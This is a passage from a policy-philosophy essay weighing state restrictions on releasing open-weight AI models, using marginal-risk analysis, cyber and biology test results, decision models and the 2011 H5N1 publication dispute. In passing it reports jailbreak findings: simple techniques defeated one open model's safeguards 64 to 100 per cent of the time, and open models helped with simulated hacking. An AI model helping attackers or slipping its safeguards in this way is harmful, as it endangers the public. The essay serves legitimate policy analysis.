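In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend the deontologist by appealing to individualism. They argue that constraints protect people one at a time, so the chance of wronging one skier should not be added to the chance of wronging another. This is a good answer for the skiers, who are different people, but a weaker one for the releases, because all twenty endanger the same public, and the risk to each member of that public grows even if we consider each person separately. The argument still helps the laboratories, since each has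 imposed a risk of only 0.5 per cent and can fairly ask why it should lose its freedom because of what nineteen others did.

A natural fix is to apply the threshold to the state's policy instead of to each release. If officials expect twenty releases and want to keep the total chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent, they can allow each one a chance of about 0.05 per cent, a tenth of what the laboratories in the example imposed. This removes the absurd result, but someone has to decide how many releases belong to one policy. If officials count ten years of releases instead of one year's, and so two hundred instead of twenty, the permitted chance for each falls to about 0.005 per cent. A government that disliked open weights could tighten the limit as much as it wanted by counting releases over a longer period.

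Alternatively, officials could keep the limit for each release but allow releases only while the total risk stayed below 1 per cent. In the example, two releases together carry a chance of just under 1 per cent, and a third takes it to about 1.5 per cent. The third laboratory would have to keep its weights private although its model was no more dangerous than the first two. Allowing releases in order of arrival would also encourage laboratories to hurry, which is bad for safety. Nozick writes that when many small risks add up to a large one, banning them all would be too strict, and a society might keep mining and railways because they are valuable while banning forced Russian roulette. But choosing releases by their value means comparing them, and officials would then do much of the weighing that the constraint was supposed to prevent.

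### Officials who overestimate danger

Another argument for a constraint is that no real state is well enough informed to decide which releases to stop, even if a perfectly informed state could sometimes rightly stop one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that officials test 1,000 models, of which 10 are above the danger threshold. The tests catch 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest. Officials would then flag about 59 models, and about 50 of those would be false alarms. Officials also have a motive to restrict too much, because they lose their jobs if they allow a disaster, while few people notice research that never took place. EFF's complaint about Anthropic's treatment is that officials may also use safety rules to punish a company they dislike. If officials could not act on their own estimates at all, the laboratories behind the 50 or so wrongly flagged models would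 be free to publish.

So would the other 9. That may be acceptable when the worst likely result is a wave of fraud, and a flat rule against interference could then do better than officials' judgment. When any of the 9 might lead to mass death, 50 mistaken refusals seem a small harm by comparison, particularly if a laboratory can appeal and get a second test within weeks. Distrust of officials is therefore a better argument for a high threshold than for an absolute constraint. It also supports a different kind of constraint from Nozick's, one that weakens as officials' evidence improves. Nozick's would bind even officials who never made a mistake.

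## How much risk release adds, and what it gives

Unless officials treat freedom to publish as absolute, they need to estimate a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what closed models, earlier open models and other sources already make possible. Counting everything an attacker could do with the model would overstate this risk, because the attacker may already be able to do much of it without the model.

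### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor and colleagues set out the best-known method for doing this in February 2024. They adapted it from threat modelling, in which computer-security engineers work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and follows six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
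2. Establish how much of this harm people could do without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law, deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition, including defences that use the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models add little marginal risk when used to search software for security flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for this, while defenders used similar tools and paid outsiders to report flaws. They knew of no attacker who had successfully automated the search with an open model, and they expected models to help defenders too. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but a fine-tuned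 open model lets people without any skill produce them, sometimes on a phone, and no provider can refuse the request. People had already suffered from this, and good defences seemed hard to find.

They also applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In biology, for example, researchers had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was on the internet. Two studies from early 2024 did test whether language models gave an advantage over internet access alone, and found no significant one. But the models people could download by late 2026 were far more capable, so those results offer little reassurance about newer models. The incomplete studies also leave the marginal risk unknown rather than showing that it is low.

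How much risk a release seems to add depends heavily on what the analyst compares it with. Suppose twenty developers release models one after another, each slightly more dangerous than the last. The twentieth may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Officials can compare a model with the latest open alternative to learn what they would gain by stopping its release. To see how far the danger has grown, they also need to compare it with what was available at some fixed date.

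### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers have repeatedly measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grew because no better open model came out in the meantime. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

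Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, allowed more for error in the scores. In May 2026, it counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and also let them attack simulated company networks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability to place GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on tests with public questions to results on tests with private ones.

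| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 if the open model must score higher |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated attacks |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | General | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

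The difference between public and private test results suggests that some of the apparent catching up comes from developers tuning their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI says its figure may be too low because of this tuning and because closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

An open model's overall lag behind closed models is also a poor guide to its lag in any particular dangerous capability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier, but at hacking it matched one from four months earlier.

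It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so its 2026 figure is an improvement for open models. But AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Barry found a longer lag after that jump, though on a different scale.

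### What a delay buys

The lag limits how long a restriction on one release can matter. If officials stopped an American laboratory from publishing the weights of the best closed model, attackers could probably download an equally capable model from someone else within three to seven months, judging by most of the 2026 figures. If the laboratory's model is no better than existing open ones, the restriction achieves almost nothing. When Amazon released Ergo on December 1, Kimi K3.1 Pro already had a higher score, so blocking Ergo would have kept little general ability from anyone, although Ergo might still have been better at some dangerous task.

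This limit applies only if other developers keep releasing models. A rule that bound all of them could have a much longer effect. For example, delaying every release by six months would keep attackers six months further behind for as long as the rule stayed in force. But one country's officials can't impose such a rule on developers elsewhere.

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. But finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix.

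Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this race. A head start works only if defenders install their protection before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

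Commey's baseline for well-resourced attackers is λ = 0.95, which means they take a little over a year on average. With invented speeds for defenders, a six-month head start succeeds about 74 per cent of the time if they need three months on average, and about 32 per cent of the time if they need a year. The same six months would probably help less in biology than in software, because vaccines and better screening of DNA orders may take years to put in place.

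Commey mainly argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. A foreign intelligence agency may steal the weights or use a rival's model, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have to wait. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which the group finds one. With Commey's baseline rates, after one year this chance is 39 per cent for sophisticated attackers and 50 per cent for ordinary defenders, so releasing the model would add more to what the defenders can do. However, these rates are assumptions, and the comparison leaves out opportunists, who have almost no other route to the model and so gain nearly all of its usefulness from a release.

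The case for withholding a model is therefore strongest when potential attackers are numerous and poorly equipped. Tse and colleagues think the largest open models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because the models require hardware and expertise. But renting access to one can be cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

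### Making a model as dangerous as possible

Attackers can modify an open-weight model after its release, so testing only the version the developer intends to release would miss what they could make it do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They trained one version further on biological tasks, with access to the web, and another on hacking competitions.

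The altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might add a little, but not much, to what people could do in biology. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release it. The study is a good example of marginal-risk testing because it compares the release with both closed and open alternatives, though OpenAI was judging its own product.

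A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons from the text they used to train models of 6.9 billion weights. The models performed about as well on unrelated tasks as they would have without the filtering. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of material removed, much more than safeguards added after training usually withstand.

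But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works better against an attacker who needs knowledge from the model than against one who already has the documents and needs help understanding them. It is also probably less useful against hacking, because a model can learn much of that skill from ordinary programming.

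### The tests of 2026

By 2026, open models were clearly useful for some cyberattacks. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It did much worse on 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker take over the target, for none of the flaws, while the best models did so for about 20.

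GLM-5.3 went further a few months later. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Researchers at Epoch AI also gave it public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users, and it produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That cost is low enough to concern anyone who has to update software on thousands of machines.

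Closed models still did better in these comparisons, but the comparisons understate what an open model adds, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Someone who uses the public version of a closed model has to get past those safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but government testers, who sell no models, also found that the safeguards of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did not stop those models from helping to develop exploits.

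An attacker may therefore be choosing between a stronger closed model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker open one that doesn't. If so, an open model six months behind the best closed one can add a great deal of risk. The amount depends on how reliably the closed model's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they always work.

There is less public evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. The safety organisation SaferAI judged the same model only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusal rates matter only if the answers would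 help someone do harm, and a person with a good written answer would still have to do much more to produce a working weapon.

### From a test to a real attacker

The simulated networks were easier to attack than well-run real ones. They had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their designers had deliberately made sure an attack could succeed. The model also started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it and gave it that initial access. The risk is therefore probably greater for a small clinic than for a bank.

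Tests can also understate the danger. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results are probably slightly low. A determined group might fine-tune a model, combine it with other tools or keep trying. In biology, researchers can test whether a model helps people plan or troubleshoot laboratory work, but they can't responsibly let volunteers carry out an attack to see whether it succeeds.

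None of these tests measures how many people want to attack, how many of them would choose an open model, or how many would give up without one. In October 2026, a wave of serious software vulnerabilities led the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to reconsider the issue in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He wrote that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, but took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The episode is weak evidence about open weights in particular, because researchers found the flaws in the programming language PHP, which were among the most serious, with the help of models from OpenAI and Google (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026).

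### What release gives

Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, and that dealing with models' dangerous abilities is urgent. According to Özcan and colleagues, the 2025 edition described a broad consensus that future models were highly likely to give significant help to motivated people with average expertise, including in creating pathogens and automating cyberattacks. These positions are compatible, because a release can be worthwhile on the whole and still need precautions.

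Open weights clearly benefit research. Some safety researchers need to examine or alter a model's internal workings, which a hosted service usually doesn't allow, and AISI has a team whose work partly depends on open weights. Closed developers also retire old models, after which nobody outside can repeat an experiment on them. Safeguards on closed models can also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed a model without filters to simulate how people behave online, including how they abuse each other.

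Independent testers rely on open weights too. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro without using the developers' services. Much of what the public knows about the dangers of open models comes from outsiders who could run them.

Open-weight models can save users a lot of money, and attackers benefit from the lower prices too. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI's actual or estimated cost per task was $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In another comparison, the costs were $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro.

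Release also lets people adapt models to needs that large companies neglect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but these uses are real, and a hosted service would serve them badly.

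These examples are weaker evidence for releasing the most capable models. A model that recognises diseased leaves on a phone cannot help anyone design a pathogen, so a ban limited to dangerous models would not cover it. Officials should count benefits as they count risks, by asking what a release adds to what people can already download. An activist under a censoring government needs a private model on her own laptop, and last year's open model may be nearly as good for that as the newest. But a hospital's security team may need the newest model, because attackers could be using it.

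Nobody has good figures for the total benefit. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models. They pointed to research on open-source software, which by one study's estimate will add about 2.2 per cent to national incomes in the long run. Software is a reasonable comparison for innovation and cost, but we can't tell from it how much an economy would lose if officials stopped the release of one model.

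### Ability, use and harm

The evidence is strongest on what open models can do. Several independent groups have found that open models trail closed ones by months, that they can carry out parts of realistic cyberattacks, and that their safeguards give little protection. We can reasonably infer that releasing them will let some attackers succeed who would otherwise have failed, especially against poorly defended computers. The inference is much weaker for a biological attack that causes mass death, because such an attack involves many steps that a model cannot perform.

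Few measurements of actual use and harm exist. To replace the assumptions in Commey's model, researchers would need to measure how quickly each group of attackers and defenders can get a substitute, how soon defenders put a new model to work, and how many casual wrongdoers give up when a model refuses. They would also need to count the attacks that open models made possible and those they helped stop. Developers cannot supply most of this information because they do not see what people do with the weights.

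Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the absence of a catastrophe from open models should not be mistaken for evidence of safety. It is some evidence, but not much if catastrophes are rare. If open models created a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, three years would still pass without one about 97 per cent of the time. If the annual chance were 0.1 per cent, the figure would be 99.7 per cent. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence about which of these risks is the real one.

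## Publication freedom as a weighty factor

Anyone who treats freedom to publish as a weighty factor has to weigh it using evidence of this quality. On this view, the state may restrict a release only if the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys. The comparison also favors publication, either by giving it extra weight or by putting the burden of proof on the state. Courts make a looser version of the same comparison when they ask whether a restriction is proportionate.

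### The rule as an inequality

Officials may restrict a release only if

p × H × s × d > B + L

The left side is the harm the restriction prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. Both sides need the same unit, such as lives.

- *p* is the added probability: how much the release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe above what attackers could bring about without it.
- *H* is the size of the harm if the catastrophe happens.
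- *s* is the share of the misuse that the rule really stops, since some attackers will steal the weights or use another model.
- *d* is how long the effect lasts, in years. It ends when attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere.
- *B* is the benefit people lose because of the rule, including any attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model.
- *L* is the extra weight for liberty, which counts against the rule even if nobody would have gained from the release.

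*L* should be small for a short delay and large for a permanent ban. Adding *L* to the benefits is safer than multiplying them by it. A multiplier would give almost no protection to an obscure model that hardly anyone wanted, because the benefits being multiplied would be close to zero.

The American judge Richard Posner proposed a similar formula for free speech, which Price (2009) reproduces in *Free speech by the numbers*. Posner multiplies the probability of harm by its size, discounts harms that lie further in the future, and weighs the result against the benefits of the speech and the cost of regulating it. Under his formula, officials should tighten a rule until the losses from tightening it slightly more would equal the gains. The formula gives no extra weight to liberty. It also counts offensiveness as a harm, which Mill would have excluded before any weighing.

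The extra weight *L* determines how large the prevented harm must be, while a burden of proof determines how sure officials must be that the harm is that large. The US Commerce Department applied something like a burden of proof in July 2024. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to conclude that restrictions on model weights were appropriate, but did not rule out future restrictions, according to a passage quoted by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank.

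### Two hundred and fifty deaths

All the figures in this example are invented. A release raises the annual probability of an attack that kills 10 million people by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, which adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. Officials consider a rule that would delay attackers' access to any equivalent model by six months and stop half of the misuse during that time. The rule would prevent 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250 expected deaths.

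Suppose the delay also causes 40 deaths by setting back medical research, defenders would gain nothing from the model, and legislators have set *L* at 80 for a six-month delay. The right side is then 120, so officials may impose the delay, but they would not be allowed to if the added probability were a tenth as large.

| Added chance of an attack per year | Expected deaths per year | Deaths the delay prevents | Verdict when costs are 120 |
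|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | 100 | 25 | Allow release |
| 0.01 percentage points | 1,000 | 250 | Delay |
| 0.1 percentage points | 10,000 | 2,500 | Delay |

The verdict changes at about 0.0048 percentage points, or one chance in 21,000, so officials only need to know whether the probability is above or below that figure. But experts who agree about everything else could easily disagree about which it is.

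The other terms can change the conclusion too. If a foreign laboratory publishes an equally capable model after two months, the delay prevents only 83 deaths. The number of lives lost to slower medical research also falls, to about 13, because researchers can switch to the foreign model. *L* stays at 80, since the first laboratory still has to keep its weights private for six months. Together these losses total 93, more than the 83 deaths prevented, so the delay is no longer justified.

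The calculation also assumes that the danger will end on a fixed date, for instance when every company that sells synthetic DNA screens its orders properly. In that case, a six-month delay removes six months of danger. But if those companies start preparing only once the weights are public, the danger both starts and ends six months later, so the delay does not shorten it.

A burden of proof matters most when officials are unsure. Suppose they think the three probabilities in the table are equally likely. The delay then prevents 925 deaths on average, almost all because of the highest estimate, and officials who go by averages will impose it. But the delay is justified in only two of the three cases, so officials who must be three-quarters sure will have to allow the release. A society that sets such a burden accepts more expected deaths in return for protection against officials who exaggerate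 the risk.

Few people have published a calculation of this kind using figures they believe. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt did so in a 2025 forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, which considered open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points and cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits were as large.

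Greenblatt nevertheless judged that release would probably do more good than harm. Open models help outside researchers study how to keep AI under human control, and he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent. He declined to campaign for such releases, and thought the benefit would be much smaller if closed developers gave safety researchers better access. One reader thought the estimate of 0.1 points was too low. Another replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models. If the second reader is right, most of the benefit disappears and Greenblatt's case for release fails.

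### A model of withholding

Withholding a model delays some people much longer than others, as Commey argues, so neither the share of misuse stopped nor the duration of the effect is really a single number. Commey's full model compares four policies: keeping an AI model hosted, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it at once with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions.

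In Commey's model, well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders find substitutes independently of each other, each at a constant rate. Commey assumes that well-resourced attackers can remove any safeguards, but that safeguards still deter some opportunists and slightly hinder defenders. Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms, with later years counting for less. Any irreversible release also subtracts a one-off loss. Harm rises at an increasing rate as attackers' abilities pull ahead of defenders'.

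In a simplified version, Commey derives the speed of substitution at which release becomes better than hosting. Imagine first that well-resourced attackers could never find a substitute. Hosting would then have some advantage over release. Let θ be that advantage as a fraction of all the harm these attackers would do if they had the model permanently, and let ρ be the yearly discount rate. Release scores better once attackers find substitutes at a yearly rate above

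ρθ / (1 − θ)

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and an invented θ of 0.6, the break-even rate is 0.525, or an average wait of 1.9 years. If well-resourced attackers would find a substitute sooner than that, withholding the model denies them too little to outweigh the drawbacks. If θ is 1 or more, misuse by opportunists or the permanence of release is enough to favour hosting, however quickly well-resourced attackers would find a substitute.

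With Commey's starting figures, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model about 1.7 years before everyone else. Immediate release with safeguards comes a close second, hosting third and minimally restricted release last. Commey then tried 2,048 other combinations of figures. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, hosting in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted release in 6.8 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on which figures Commey allowed, and they are not probabilities. Hosting was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with a narrower range of figures and 32.3 per cent with a wider one. Hosting also did far better where opportunists did a lot of harm.

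Commey's analysis leaves out the risk that the selected defenders will leak the AI model. It includes the danger that a hosting company will spy on users, censor them or cut them off only as part of broader totals that nobody has measured. The analyst also has to decide how harmful a catastrophe would be, so the analysis cannot settle how bad a one-in-10,000 chance of mass death is.

It also has no equivalent of *L*. Privacy and local control count as benefits, but the laboratory chooses its own policy, so there is no coercion to count against it. If the state had to impose the head start for defenders, anyone who gives liberty extra weight would deduct something from that option's score. The head start scores 0.39 higher than hosting in the model's units but only 0.045 higher than immediate release with safeguards, so a small deduction would put immediate release ahead.

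### The bird flu papers

Governments and scientists have weighed a publication against a possible catastrophe before. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who caught it, but had not spread easily from person to person (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

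The teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. According to Ehrlich's *H5N1* (2014), White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. In December 2011, the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board was unanimous, and its main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of deliberate misuse, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

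In an interview quoted by The Manitoban, Kawaoka objected that leaving out the details would make them harder for legitimate scientists to get but would not stop people who wanted to do harm. Commey later expressed the same worry in equations. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing the full papers later would do more for public health than publishing parts of them quickly, UN News reported in *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012).

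The board met again in March and changed its advice. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members support unrestricted communication of research unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant near-term risk, or the risk is so great that no benefit could justify it. They unanimously favoured publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

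The majority thought that Fouchier's altered viruses were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not soon help an attacker. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding information. The minority thought the viruses were both transmissible and about as dangerous as the original, and that existing surveillance was too poor to make quick use of the data. Both groups applied the same rule, read the same manuscripts and heard the same security briefing, but they disagreed about *p* and *B*.

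The board had no legal power to stop either paper. The Dutch government did have such a power, and required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. If he had published without it, he could have faced up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). His employer challenged the requirement and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling, reasoning that the employer had no case once Fouchier had his licence. The American case is therefore a precedent for weighing publication freedom against other concerns, but not for coercion, which only the Dutch government used.

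Model weights differ from these papers in ways that affect both sides of the inequality. The journals could have left out the method and still warned that H5N1 might become able to spread between mammals. An AI developer cannot cut dangerous content from a finished model in the same way, though it can try to keep such material out of the training data. To use Fouchier's paper, a reader would also have needed a laboratory and skill in working with viruses, and could not have used the paper to troubleshoot a failed experiment, as they might use a model. Experts can read a manuscript and debate what it would enable, but they have to test a model to find out.

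Restricting weights takes less away from honest users than restricting publication does, because a laboratory that withholds weights can still host the model, so most of those users keep some access to its abilities. Virologists who were refused the details of the experiments would have had no comparable substitute. The board wanted a secure way to share sensitive details with people who needed them, but found that nobody had built one.

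### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

People who agree that benefits and risks should be weighed still disagree about open weights. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and former EFF board member, was for years one of the best-known advocates of open-source software. Yet he argued in The Economist that, as models become more capable, the risk of misuse at some point becomes "clearly too great", whatever people can learn from the weights, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*.

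Lessig did not think the models of 2024 had reached that point. In an interview for Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he accepted that poorer countries may get AI only through open projects. He compared release to giving away a bomb that nobody can defuse, and said he might worry less if chips had a remote off-switch or if users could not remove safeguards. In terms of the inequality, he expected *p* to grow with each generation of models and thought better engineering could lower it.

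In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) first consider whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. They would spread it widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put biology in the second group, because a new virus can spread long before anyone has a vaccine. They say the same of attacks on power grids and water systems. These systems often run old software that nobody can update promptly, because the systems cannot be shut down or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. The Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates, is much easier to defend. They want governments to agree never to allow the release of weights for a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

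The companies that signed the open letter Microsoft published on July 24, 2026 reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They also argued that many teams working on open models will find and fix more flaws. They considered it risky to rely on a few closed models, because a breach of one, or a fault that outsiders couldn't see, would affect everyone who depended on it.

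Anthropic replied on July 27. It called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control. But it thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. It argued that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well, as the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines had shown. Anthropic wanted both open and closed models tested before release to settle such questions. It saw little point in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, which means *s* would be close to zero.

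The signatories' argument about defence concerns only cybersecurity, and Anthropic's main example is biological, so both could be right. If defenders find a flaw in a browser first, the developer can fix it once and send the update to everyone. But a hospital with old equipment may wait years for a fix, or never get one. Knowing how to make a virus more dangerous may help vaccine researchers a little, but they still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Officials should therefore estimate the balance between attack and defence separately for each kind of attack and add up the results.

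Defenders may also lose more from a rule than attackers do, because defenders obey it. In the earlier example, suppose that defenders would use the model to prevent 300 deaths a year from other attacks. The six-month delay stops only half of the misuse but keeps the model from all of these defenders, so 150 more people die. The delay's total harm rises from 120 to 270, which exceeds the 250 deaths it prevents, so it is no longer justified.

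Officials may be able to reduce that loss without publishing anything. After hosted models refused to read the attack code in Hugging Face's logs, the company recommended that defenders keep a vetted model ready on their own machines. Commey suggests another option, an emergency mode with a tamper-evident log of its use, which the hosting company would authorise for identified responders to serious attacks, such as those at hospitals and power companies. If such arrangements worked for small hospitals as well as large companies, the defensive case for immediate release would be much weaker.

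### Tiny chances of enormous harms

Under Feinberg's rule about gravity, a large enough harm can offset almost any improbability, and the inequality has the same weakness. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive means eight expected deaths. But if officials also count the people who would never be born, say ten trillion, the figure rises to over 10,000, and almost any restriction passes the test.

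Ignoring risks below a set probability would prevent this. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, J. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of setting fire to the atmosphere would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. The calculations put the real risk below that, and the test went ahead. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, so Compton was willing to accept a risk that a plain calculation of expected deaths might have ruled out. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a limit near Compton's for the risk of losing control of AI, though not specifically for open weights. But if the limit applies to each release separately, small risks can still add up to a large one, as they do with the twenty laboratories.

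A better rule is for officials to put a probability into the inequality only if it rests on evidence that people can investigate. This excludes the wildest scenarios, where nobody has any basis for saying one in a billion instead of one in a trillion. Greenblatt's 0.1 percentage points may be badly wrong, but it rests on evidence about things such as how many terrorists would try and how many people Covid-19 killed. The rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because the highest of several reasonable estimates can still dominate the average, as it did when the three figures in the example averaged 925.

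### Who supplies the numbers

Another complaint is that the figures are guesses by people with something to gain. Anthropic sells access to closed models. The letter's signatories include chip makers and cloud companies, which sell the hardware and services that people need to run open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), found Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible, but noted that restricting access may favour large AI companies. Commey describes the incentives on both sides. A company that withholds a model keeps the revenue from it, but doesn't bear the harm from attacks that other people could have used the model to stop. A company that releases one may gain users and hurt its rivals, while the harm from misuse falls on strangers.

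The bird flu dispute had the same problem. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that the 22 experts at the World Health Organization meeting included both lead researchers and representatives of the agency that had funded their work. Ehrlich, a retired judge, argues that an agency has a stake in publishing research it thought important enough to fund. She wanted an independent commission with its own staff and budget, and wanted the funder to have a limited role in discussing its own projects.

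Scientists also disagreed about whether quantitative analysis could help. In 2014, after accidents at American government laboratories, one group called for scientists to stop creating potential pandemic viruses until someone produced a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. A rival group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such analyses are hard to get right because research often has unexpected results. Epstein reports that the government stopped funding some of this work that October and paid a private contractor for a risk-benefit analysis, which arrived in 2016.

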